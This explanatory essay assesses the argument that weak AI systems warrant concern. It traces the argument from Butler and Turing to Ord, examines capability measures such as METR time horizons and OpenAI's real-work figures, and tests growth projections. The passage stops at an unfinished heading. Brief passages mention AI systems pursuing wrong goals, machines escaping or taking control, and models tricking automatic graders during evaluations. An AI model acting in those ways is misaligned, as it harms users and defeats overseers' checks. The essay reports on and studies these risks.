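# Why limited, harmless AI systems may still warrant concern: how to judge the argument from decades of rapid growth

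## What the argument says and where it came from

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), AI systems could do very little. One program played a single board game, another answered questions on a single subject, and their mistakes did little harm. Some writers have argued that even weak systems deserve concern, because they improve quickly and people will need time to prepare for more capable ones. Samuel Butler put a version of this argument into a novel in 1872, before electronic computers existed. Alan Turing made it on the radio in 1951, and people who work on AI safety still rely on it.

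*Capability* here means what an AI system can do when it tries, which may differ from what it tends to do and from what its operators allow it to do. A *limited system* is one whose faults now do little harm, either because it can do little or because its operators allow it to do little.

### The premises and the conclusion

In its modern form the argument has five premises.

1. AI capability has grown at a rate that people can measure.
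2. This growth will probably continue long enough to matter.
3. The growth may speed itself up, because AI can help with the research that produces better AI.
4. Greater capability can turn harmless faults into serious ones, unless safety keeps pace.
5. Nobody knows the dates, and preparation is slow.

The conclusion is that people have reason for some concern now, while many systems are still limited.

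The argument uses *trend extrapolation*, which means predicting a quantity by assuming that its past pattern of growth will continue. Steady exponential growth is easiest to describe by its *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, so a person who judges it by its present size can be badly wrong within a decade. When AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the effect is called *research feedback*, or *recursive self-improvement* if AI does the work alone.

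The most important faults are *misalignment*, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. A program that recommends films may pursue clicks when its owner wanted satisfied customers, and those customers may waste some evenings as a result. The same kind of mismatch in a system that manages a hospital's drug supply could harm patients. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and it is best given as a spread of probabilities. *Lead time* is how long a safeguard, a research field or a law takes to become ready for use. If timelines were certain and long, or lead times very short, people could safely wait.

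The argument needs all of its premises except research feedback. Feedback shortens the time available, but steady growth without it would still lead to the same place later. If growth stops soon, limited systems stay limited. If more capable systems are no more dangerous than weak ones, growth is good news. Without past growth, there would be no more reason to worry about today's chatbots than about household appliances.

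Accepting the argument doesn't require thinking that a catastrophe is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader puts the chance of continued rapid growth at one half, and the chance that safety then falls seriously behind at one fifth. The chance of both is one tenth. That reader expects things to go well, but could still think it sensible to fund research on safeguards and monitor the trend. The conclusion also doesn't imply any particular policy, so someone could accept it and oppose every AI law proposed so far.

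### From Butler to Ord

Butler's version fills a chapter of *Erewhon* (1872) called "The Book of the Machines", which the narrator presents as his translation of a treatise by a writer in an imaginary country. The treatise discusses steam engines, clocks and watches. One locomotive can whistle a warning to another, but only because a driver is there to hear it. This writer grants that these machines are harmless and says, "I fear none of the existing machines". He fears how quickly they are changing. Conscious beings have existed for perhaps twenty million years, he argues, while machines have made their great strides in the last thousand. He does not expect human powers to advance nearly as fast, and he would not put much trust in a machine's moral sense.

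Most of the modern argument is already here, but without any measurements. Some of the author's guesses were good. He imagined machines that could hear for themselves and use a language as intricate as human speech, and people now talk to machines that answer fluently. He also noticed that machines often shrink as they improve. But he gave no date, beyond remarking that the world might last another twenty million years, so no later event could have proved him wrong. He also went far beyond concern and wanted his countrymen to destroy their more advanced machines while they still could. Butler had toyed with the same idea in an 1863 essay, in which he called for "war to the death" against machines of every sort. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, places that essay first in a timeline of such ideas. Readers who took the essay literally would have given up a century and a half of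 useful machines, none of which posed the danger they were trying to avert.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk of May 1951, Turing described how people used the computers of the time. A mathematician planned the whole calculation in advance and wanted as little doubt as possible about the outcome. Turing thought that imitating a brain would probably require a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, mainly for storage. It would also require a program that nobody knew how to write. Yet he called the danger of machines more intelligent than people "remote but not astronomically remote", and expected it within the next thousand years if it came at all.

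His reason concerned the growth of intelligence. He said that the pig or the rat could in theory also supersede humanity, but nobody worries about it because people have lived beside both for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer. In a second talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he went further, saying that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

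Turing also thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that an examiner would find it extremely hard to tell the machine from a person. That did not happen by 2000. According to Works in Progress' *AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT* (2022), conversation programs long depended on prepared replies or on guessing the next word from the last few, until researchers at Google published a new design, the transformer, in 2017. By late 2022 a program called Cicero was negotiating in plain English with human players of the board game Diplomacy, who did not know that they were dealing with a machine. So Turing was right that machines would converse this well, but his date was some two decades too early. His remark about storage also gives a reason to be wary of treating growth in hardware as growth in capability, since ordinary computers passed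 a hundred times the Manchester machine's storage long before any of them could hold such a conversation.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, added research feedback to the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, proposing that machines could help design better machines. The machines he knew were better than people at routine calculation and worse at anything that took imagination. Good still thought it more likely than not that someone would build a machine far beyond the cleverest human within the twentieth century. No one did, which makes this the clearest failed forecast in the argument's history.

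Five years later Good stated the practical conclusion more carefully than earlier writers had. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he wrote that the chance of such a machine arriving soon might be small, but that the consequences would be so large, good or bad, that "it is not too early to entertain the possibility". He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he proposed an association for the purpose. His reasoning in that passage does not depend on whether he was right about when the machine would arrive.

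In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom conceded that the history of AI was "littered with broken promises", but argued that human-level machine intelligence might well appear within the next half century. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he compared humanity facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb", a phrase the Financial Times quoted in *Artificial intelligence* (2016). The comparison was strange to read in 2014, when the best Go programs had only recently reached the level of a strong amateur. Works in Progress describes most AI of that year as "immature and feeble".

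In the same year the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek made the case in The Independent. Their examples of recent progress were self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and telephone assistants such as Siri, and they expected far greater advances in the coming decades. They asked what people would do if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. Somebody would surely start preparing, yet they found little serious research on the comparable question about AI outside a handful of non-profit institutes. That was 34 years after the date by which Good had hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards, which is fair evidence that preparation is slow, or at least slow to begin.

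The argument's step from capability to danger comes partly from fiction. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots have one rule, which is to serve people and guard them from harm. They follow it so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. Russell turned the idea into a technical point in a short essay for the website Edge in 2015. He wrote that being better at making decisions is different from making better decisions. AI researchers had worked on methods for reaching a given goal and had mostly left the choice of goal to others. A machine with a slightly wrong goal will pursue it more effectively as its methods improve. Russell wrote that researchers did not yet understand how much better decision-making raises the risk from small errors in a machine's values. He also gave several reasons for optimism, including the large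 amount of written evidence about what people want.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, restated the argument in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. AI had become much more impressive by then. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, had taught itself chess and Go from scratch in hours, and other systems translated between languages almost as well as human translators. Ord still thought that no existing or foreseeable system threatened humanity at large. He wanted work to begin because progress might come suddenly and adequate preparation might take more than a couple of decades. He also thought the two camps were closer than they looked. Both expected human-level AI to be decades away, but they disagreed about whether a threat that distant should concern anyone yet.

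### What the early versions can teach

Each of these writers applied the argument to the machines of their day, so we can now compare what they expected with what happened. They were fairly accurate about capability. Machines were feeble in 1951, 1965 and 2014 and later became far more capable, though the dates Turing and Good gave for particular achievements were too early. We can learn much less from the record about danger. Machines have not taken control of anything in the way Butler or Turing described, but until recently no machine was capable enough for the idea to be tested.

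Histories of AI risk are also selective. They include the people who expected thinking machines, and AI did eventually advance, but they omit those who extrapolated other technologies just as confidently and were wrong. A few correct predictions from such a list are weak evidence that extrapolation works in general.

Butler made nearly the same argument in 1872, which is a problem for anyone who uses it today. Concern had no practical use then, because his readers had at least a century to spare and could not have designed a safeguard for a machine whose workings nobody could yet imagine. If the argument sounds equally convincing in every generation, we can't use its plausibility to decide which generation should act on it. That depends on three things Butler had no figures for: how fast capability is growing, how long the causes of that growth will last, and how the remaining time compares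 with the time needed to develop safeguards.

### AI in December 2026

The words "weak and harmless" no longer describe the leading systems. The strongest models now work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that make them. The old question about future systems now partly applies to these models.

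Much of the AI in daily use is still limited, however. A robot vacuum cleaner that misjudges a staircase breaks itself. A shop's recommender suggests a second kettle to someone who has just bought one, and a customer-service assistant that can only look up orders will at worst give a wrong delivery date. The vacuum cleaner is limited because it cannot do much, but the assistant may run on a very capable model that its operator has restricted to a single task. In such cases the growth in capability has already happened, and the operator could widen the system's permissions in an afternoon.

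### Which premises divide people

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about how good AI is or about what they value. They used episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, which are long interviews, many of them with scientists and technologists. They had language models break each guest's opinions about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, then sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, value judgements and definitions.

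The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk (here, the risk that AI destroys humanity) with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions could not both be true. Within those pairs, the researchers looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else. If people disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often they used it, the two columns below would match.

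| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Forecasts account for more than twice their share of the disagreement, and current facts for about half of theirs. For the five premises, this suggests that people will mostly accept that AI has grown more capable but disagree about whether the growth will continue, whether it reinforces itself, and whether capability brings danger. The arguments that Koçak and colleagues catalogued fit that reading. Ten speakers on the optimistic side saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and five held that AI lacks the drives that would make it a threat because it is designed rather than evolved. Among the pessimists, ten warned of self-improving systems that escape control.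 Only three argued specifically that the damage a system does when it fails grows with its capability, although the case for worrying about limited systems depends most on that premise.

The percentages deserve some caution because the host chose the podcast guests and language models did the sorting. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but their check did not cover the later comparison of pairs. Some support comes from an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months. It also traced their differences mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs, and it changed few minds.

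A larger difficulty is that the guests were arguing about human extinction, a much stronger claim than the conclusion at issue here. In one of the study's pairs, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, holds that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system, and that a failure would leave no second chance. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, because AI will improve gradually and people will develop countermeasures as it does. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about whether progress will be gradual enough for safety work to keep up. But somebody has to build LeCun's countermeasures in time, so his optimism is compatible with the modest conclusion and even depends on people acting as if it were true.

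## Choosing a measure of AI capability

LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for countermeasures to keep up, but Yampolskiy does not. To judge who is closer to the truth, we have to measure progress, and the answer depends heavily on what we measure. Computer storage, for example, was a poor guide to when machines would be able to hold a conversation.

There are three main kinds of measures of capability itself. Some researchers combine many test scores into one number. Others estimate the longest task a model can complete, measured by the hours a skilled person would need to do it. More recently, a few organisations have begun to record how often AI succeeds at jobs their own staff need done. All three kinds show fast improvement, but they imply very different levels of ability today.

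### Merged benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. Any single benchmark is useful for only a short time. Nearly every model fails it at first, and nearly every model passes it a few years later. In both cases, the scores don't show which models are better.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch uses all the scores to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record.

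A score of 174 means little by itself, because Epoch chose where the scale starts and how big a point is. A model at 174 is not twice as capable as one at 87, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C. Linking points to task length gives them some meaning. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. By that rule, task length has doubled 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which is close to the rate researchers find by measuring task length directly.

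The match is only partly reassuring, because both measures lean towards tasks that a computer can mark. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three metrics that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can check answers in those fields automatically, so they can train their models directly on such tasks. Epoch found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, which it ran without giving the models external tools, though it had too little early data to be sure. A reader who saw only the programming results could easily conclude that AI was speeding up at everything.

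### Time horizons, step by step

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by task length. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length describes how hard the task is, and says nothing about how long the model runs. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they get right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

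1. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. They work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.
2. METR gives the model suitable tools and runs it six times on each task. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for attempts that tricked the marking program without doing the work.
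3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with success on one axis and the logarithm of task length on the other. The curve runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. On a logarithmic axis, the step from one minute to two is as big as the step from ten hours to twenty.
4. METR reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

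The formula for the curve appears in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). It is easiest to follow in terms of odds. Let *p* be the model's chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, and let *h* be its 50% horizon. Then

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^β

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side reaches 4.

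For example, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter one, and the odds of success are 4 times as high at the shorter one, so 10.7^β = 4 and β is about 0.58. With that slope, halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 1.5.

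| Task length for a person | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 h 49 min | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 h 25 min | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 h 12 min | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 36 min | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 27 min | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The 80% figure is so much shorter because the curve is shallow. This model's success rate rises only slowly as tasks get easier, so a task must be much easier before the model is fairly dependable. With a steeper curve, where β is 1, the 80% horizon would have been a quarter of the 50% horizon, or about 72 minutes.

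The exact numbers are less certain than they look. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too shallow, which had generally lowered the 80% figures. The method can also give a model a lower headline score, the 50% horizon, for doing strictly better. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now be steeper, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

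### METR's update of November 2026

By spring 2026, few available tasks were hard enough to test the best models. METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that one model's uncertainty range ran from 5 to 66 hours.

METR responded with a new set of measurements on November 20, 2026. It added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks that a program cannot easily mark. On tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours among public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, published in March 2025 and covering the years since 2019, was about seven months.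 On the coding and optimisation tasks in the new set, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

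The 3.6-month doubling time applies to one kind of work. AI systems have also improved at the judgement tasks, but nobody has yet estimated a doubling time for that improvement.

### Success on real work

Some companies now publish figures from jobs that their employees actually give to AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published such figures in *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and updated them in November. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, in March 2026 AI agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, and by October they completed 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, so the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

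These averages hide large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of other models, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models for users. They also needed close supervision, because work that looked complete could contain serious mistakes. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate progress if staff began to hand over harder jobs, and overstate it if they learned to avoid jobs that agents do badly.

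Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a more controlled test. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

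Epoch's test also shows a weakness in Epoch's own index. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on the index, so a buyer who relied on that single merged score would have expected them to do equally well. On this work, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, about 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. One small research group's jobs are a narrow sample, and another employer might well find the order reversed.

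### How far benchmarks are from ordinary work

Naam mainly objects that the benchmark charts badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compared company data with the horizons predicted from the models' index scores. At an 80% success rate, he puts the real-work horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The predictions were 41 and 33 times longer.

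Part of that gap arises because METR times workers who are new to the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would be. A specialist who knows the project may be faster, by as much as ten times according to an estimate Naam cites. A job that METR counts as five hours could then take that specialist half an hour. Even allowing for the full tenfold difference, the predictions are still three or four times too long.

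The tasks themselves probably explain much of the rest. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes METR's admission that its original tasks mostly involved no other people or agents, rarely punished a single mistake, and took place in surroundings that changed only when the model changed them. When METR scored its tasks for this kind of messiness, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. That is a fair point about models of early 2025, but OpenAI's agents have since passed 30% on real tasks of several hours, so the earlier low scores did not mean that progress on messy work would stall.

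Automatic marking also overstates what the models can do. A program can check whether code runs, but the people who maintain the software also have to work with that code afterwards. In work listed among METR's *Notes*, researchers looked at AI agents' software fixes that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests and found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

METR concedes most of this. It says on its own page that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs, or even do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. It expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Naam's criticism of the *level* therefore applies mainly to people who quote the chart as if it covered all work, and it largely succeeds against them.

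Naam's other claim, that the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons is widening, matters more for the argument about limited systems. If real-work horizons stayed 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, they would only be delayed, reaching any given length about five doublings later, which is 18 months at METR's current rate. A widening gap would mean that real-work horizons are doubling more slowly than benchmark horizons. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

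We can make a rough estimate by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four percentages, treating each band as a single task length near its middle. The 50% horizon on real work then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months, which is close to the benchmark rate. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents improved a great deal at long jobs, though they still often fail them, but became only slightly more reliable on short ones. These estimates are imprecise because there are only two data points for each month, and the 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond the data. Still, they show how Naam can be right about slow progress while OpenAI truthfully reports that success on long tasks has doubled.

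### Who did the timing

Every time horizon depends on how long people took to complete the tasks, and METR timed few people. Witkin counts 286 successful human attempts on 97 of the main tasks, or about three per task, mostly by people whom METR's staff knew professionally. He also objects that METR rewarded slow work by paying them by the hour, but it also paid sizeable bonuses for finishing quickly, so the incentive to work slowly was weaker than he suggests.

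The sample is smallest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. Cost is one reason so few were timed. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

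Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than their growth. If every human time were twice too long, every model's horizon would be twice too long as well, but the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of such errors by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole analysis. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but an error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

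The choice of tasks can distort the results more than the timing does. When METR moved to the 228-task set, its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the mix of tasks changed. Publicly available tasks can also distort the results, since a model may have seen the answers in training. When METR recalculated without them, most models' results barely changed, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model was simply good at the few that were removed. Whichever explanation is right, removing a few tasks cut the model's result by almost five hours.

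### Reliability, and what a point is worth

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, has objected to the 50% standard. Most people can't rely on a tool that fails half the time, and the choice of threshold greatly changes the result. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to a 99% success rate shrinks the model's horizon from almost five hours to about seven seconds. The seven-second figure is unreliable because METR's curves fit very short tasks badly, but no one has a trustworthy 99% figure to replace it. METR explains that measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

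METR replies that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so higher thresholds probably follow the same trend. That is true of its benchmark, but the rough calculation from OpenAI's data suggests that it may not be true of real work. Marcus has the stronger argument on this point until someone publishes good measurements at high reliability.

An unreliable AI system can still be important. A hospital could not use a program that gets half its drug doses wrong, but a mathematician could make excellent use of one that finds a correct proof one time in a hundred, if a computer can reject the ninety-nine wrong ones. Someone trying to break into a network may likewise need only one success and lose little by failing. A 50% horizon is a poor guide to which jobs AI can take over, but it can be a reasonable guide to what AI might do when failures have minor consequences and people can try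 again.

Another problem is that benchmark scores can rank models without showing how far apart they are in capability. A rise from 40% to 50% on one test might need a small refinement, while the next ten points might need a breakthrough, or the reverse. Combining tests doesn't solve this, because the size of a point on the combined scale still depends on the statistical model behind it. Time horizons use a familiar unit, but going from one hour to two may not be as large an advance as going from ten to twenty.

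This does little to weaken the claim that AI has become more capable, because that claim depends only on how the models rank, and later models have scored higher on all the measures above. It weakens claims that progress is accelerating or slowing down more, because those compare the sizes of improvements, and a curve that bends upwards on one scale can be straight on another.

### Questions to ask of a capability chart

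To interpret the figure of 27 hours in METR's November update, a reader needs to know what counted as success and who decided. A program could check the answers, so the figure measures performance on well-defined technical tasks, not on work that a manager has to read and approve. The figure is for a 50% success rate, and anyone planning to rely on a model should look for the smaller 80% figure before quoting the 27 hours. It also matters whose hours these are, since a task that takes 27 hours for someone capable but new to the system may take the person who built it only a short day.

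It also matters how many tasks are near the top of the chart, and whether anyone did them under timed conditions. If the last point on the line depends on a few tasks whose times were estimated, it should have a wide margin of error. Two further checks for a trend are whether the makers changed the tasks along the way and whether the growth also appears in a different kind of measure. Growth in AI capability does appear in other kinds of measure, but the doubling time of 3.6 months has so far appeared in them only for work that is easy to mark.

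A capability chart also cannot show what an operator allows a model to do. To know how much harm a customer-service assistant could do, its owner would need a separate list of the systems it can reach and the actions it can take.

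## Projecting the trend and testing the projection

The argument's second premise is that AI capability will keep growing long enough to matter. To project the growth, a forecaster needs only a starting value and a doubling time. If a quantity is *h*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The formula gives absurd answers when extended over decades. At METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, a time horizon would double almost 67 times in 20 years, growing by a factor of about 10^20. The best public time horizon, 27 hours, would become 3 × 10^21 hours, about 26 million times the age of the universe. No task is that long, so eventually the trend must end or the measure must stop making sense.

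Shorter projections are easy to misread too. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) projected METR's older doubling time of seven months forward and concluded that AI systems would be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. Six years contain just over ten doublings, which would multiply the length of the tasks AI systems can finish by about 1,200. But no one has defined a sense in which finishing tasks a thousand times longer makes a model a thousand times as capable.

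### How few doublings the argument needs

The argument does not depend on growth continuing at this rate for 20 years. A working life of 40 years, at 2,000 hours a year, comes to 80,000 hours. A system that could complete a single task of that length would be far beyond anything that exists today, yet 80,000 hours is only about 11.5 doublings from 27 hours.

| Task length | Doublings from 27 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 2 years |
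|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months | 5 years |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | 12 years |
| Working life (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | 3.5 years | 6.7 years | 23 years |

Other technologies have kept doubling for longer than this. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for more than 50 years. That is about 25 doublings, more than twice as many as the bottom row of the table requires.

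The starting point matters less than one might expect. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% success horizon for real work at OpenAI at only 16 minutes. Starting there adds fewer than seven doublings, so a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would still reach the length of a working life in five and a half years.

The speed of growth matters far more. In the rough estimate from OpenAI's figures, the 80% horizon on real work rose from 13 minutes to 16 in seven months, a doubling time of nearly two years. At that pace, reaching 80,000 hours would take about 35 years. So one reader could expect such a system around 2030 and another around 2060, though both dates assume steady exponential growth. The later date rests on very little data, but a reader who finds real work more informative than benchmarks has some reason to prefer it.

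### What intuition gets wrong

Many people find even the slower of these projections hard to believe. O'Neill and colleagues quote the physicist Albert Bartlett, who thought humanity's greatest shortcoming was its failure to understand exponential growth. They add that people tend to expect change to follow a straight line.

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extrapolate exponentially growing numbers and graphs by intuition. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Faster growth led to larger errors. Explaining exponential growth to participants first did not improve their answers, and those who dealt with growing quantities in daily life did no better.

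People can also overestimate growth. In *Trend Damping* (2013), Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers asked participants to continue various series. The participants usually expected an upward trend to weaken more than it did, but their forecasts were too high when a series was already slowing down or had only a shallow slope. Someone who relies on intuition will therefore probably underestimate AI while its growth is exponential and overestimate it once the growth has started to slow. We can't tell from these biases alone which of the two is at work now.

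A chart's scale affects how well people project a trend. When Florian Hutzler and colleagues (2021) asked people to extrapolate the course of an epidemic, participants did much better with a logarithmic axis, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line.

### Comparing old projections with results

A better way to check a projection is to make the same kind of projection from an earlier date. In March 2025 the best horizon was about one hour, and METR estimated that it was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026, twenty months later. Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours. Going from one hour to 27 in that time takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, so the projection was too low.

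The two figures are not strictly comparable, because METR used a different and harder set of tasks in 2026. But even if its new human times were too long by a factor of 2.3, the typical difference between two people's times, the true figure would be about 12 hours, still well above 7. Some corrections would raise the figure. ErnestScribbler found that including people's failed attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%.

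Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, tested the trend more fairly by writing down a prediction in advance. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 because growth seemed to have sped up recently, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra published a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to the original forecast, so one early result well above the trend had made the forecast look worse than it was.

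A prediction that growth would slow has been less accurate so far. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November, METR still found a doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year, though the prediction covers another year.

### Why early data cannot locate the bend

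The best-known objection to all such projections is that exponential growth never lasts. An epidemic grows exponentially at first and then slows as it runs out of people to infect. The result is an *S-curve*, growth that starts out exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. The usual formula is

*h*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the date of the bend, when the quantity reaches half its ceiling and its monthly increases start to shrink.

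Long before the bend, this formula is almost the same as the ordinary exponential *K* × e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)). If we double the ceiling and move the bend later by one doubling time, the early part of the curve hardly changes. We can therefore estimate the growth rate from early data, but we can't tell whether the ceiling is low and near or high and far away.

At any moment, the S-curve is below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling, for example, it is 1% below. If time horizons had a ceiling of 270 hours, today's 27 hours would leave room for only about three more doublings, but the best model would be just 10% below the exponential trend.

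Nobody could detect a gap that small in METR's data. METR's March 2026 correction to its curves reduced some recent models' 50% horizons by as much as 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. Even at the bend, the S-curve is only one doubling behind the exponential. At the current rate, that is a delay of 3.6 months, which a company could also cause by releasing a model late.

### The Wharton attempt

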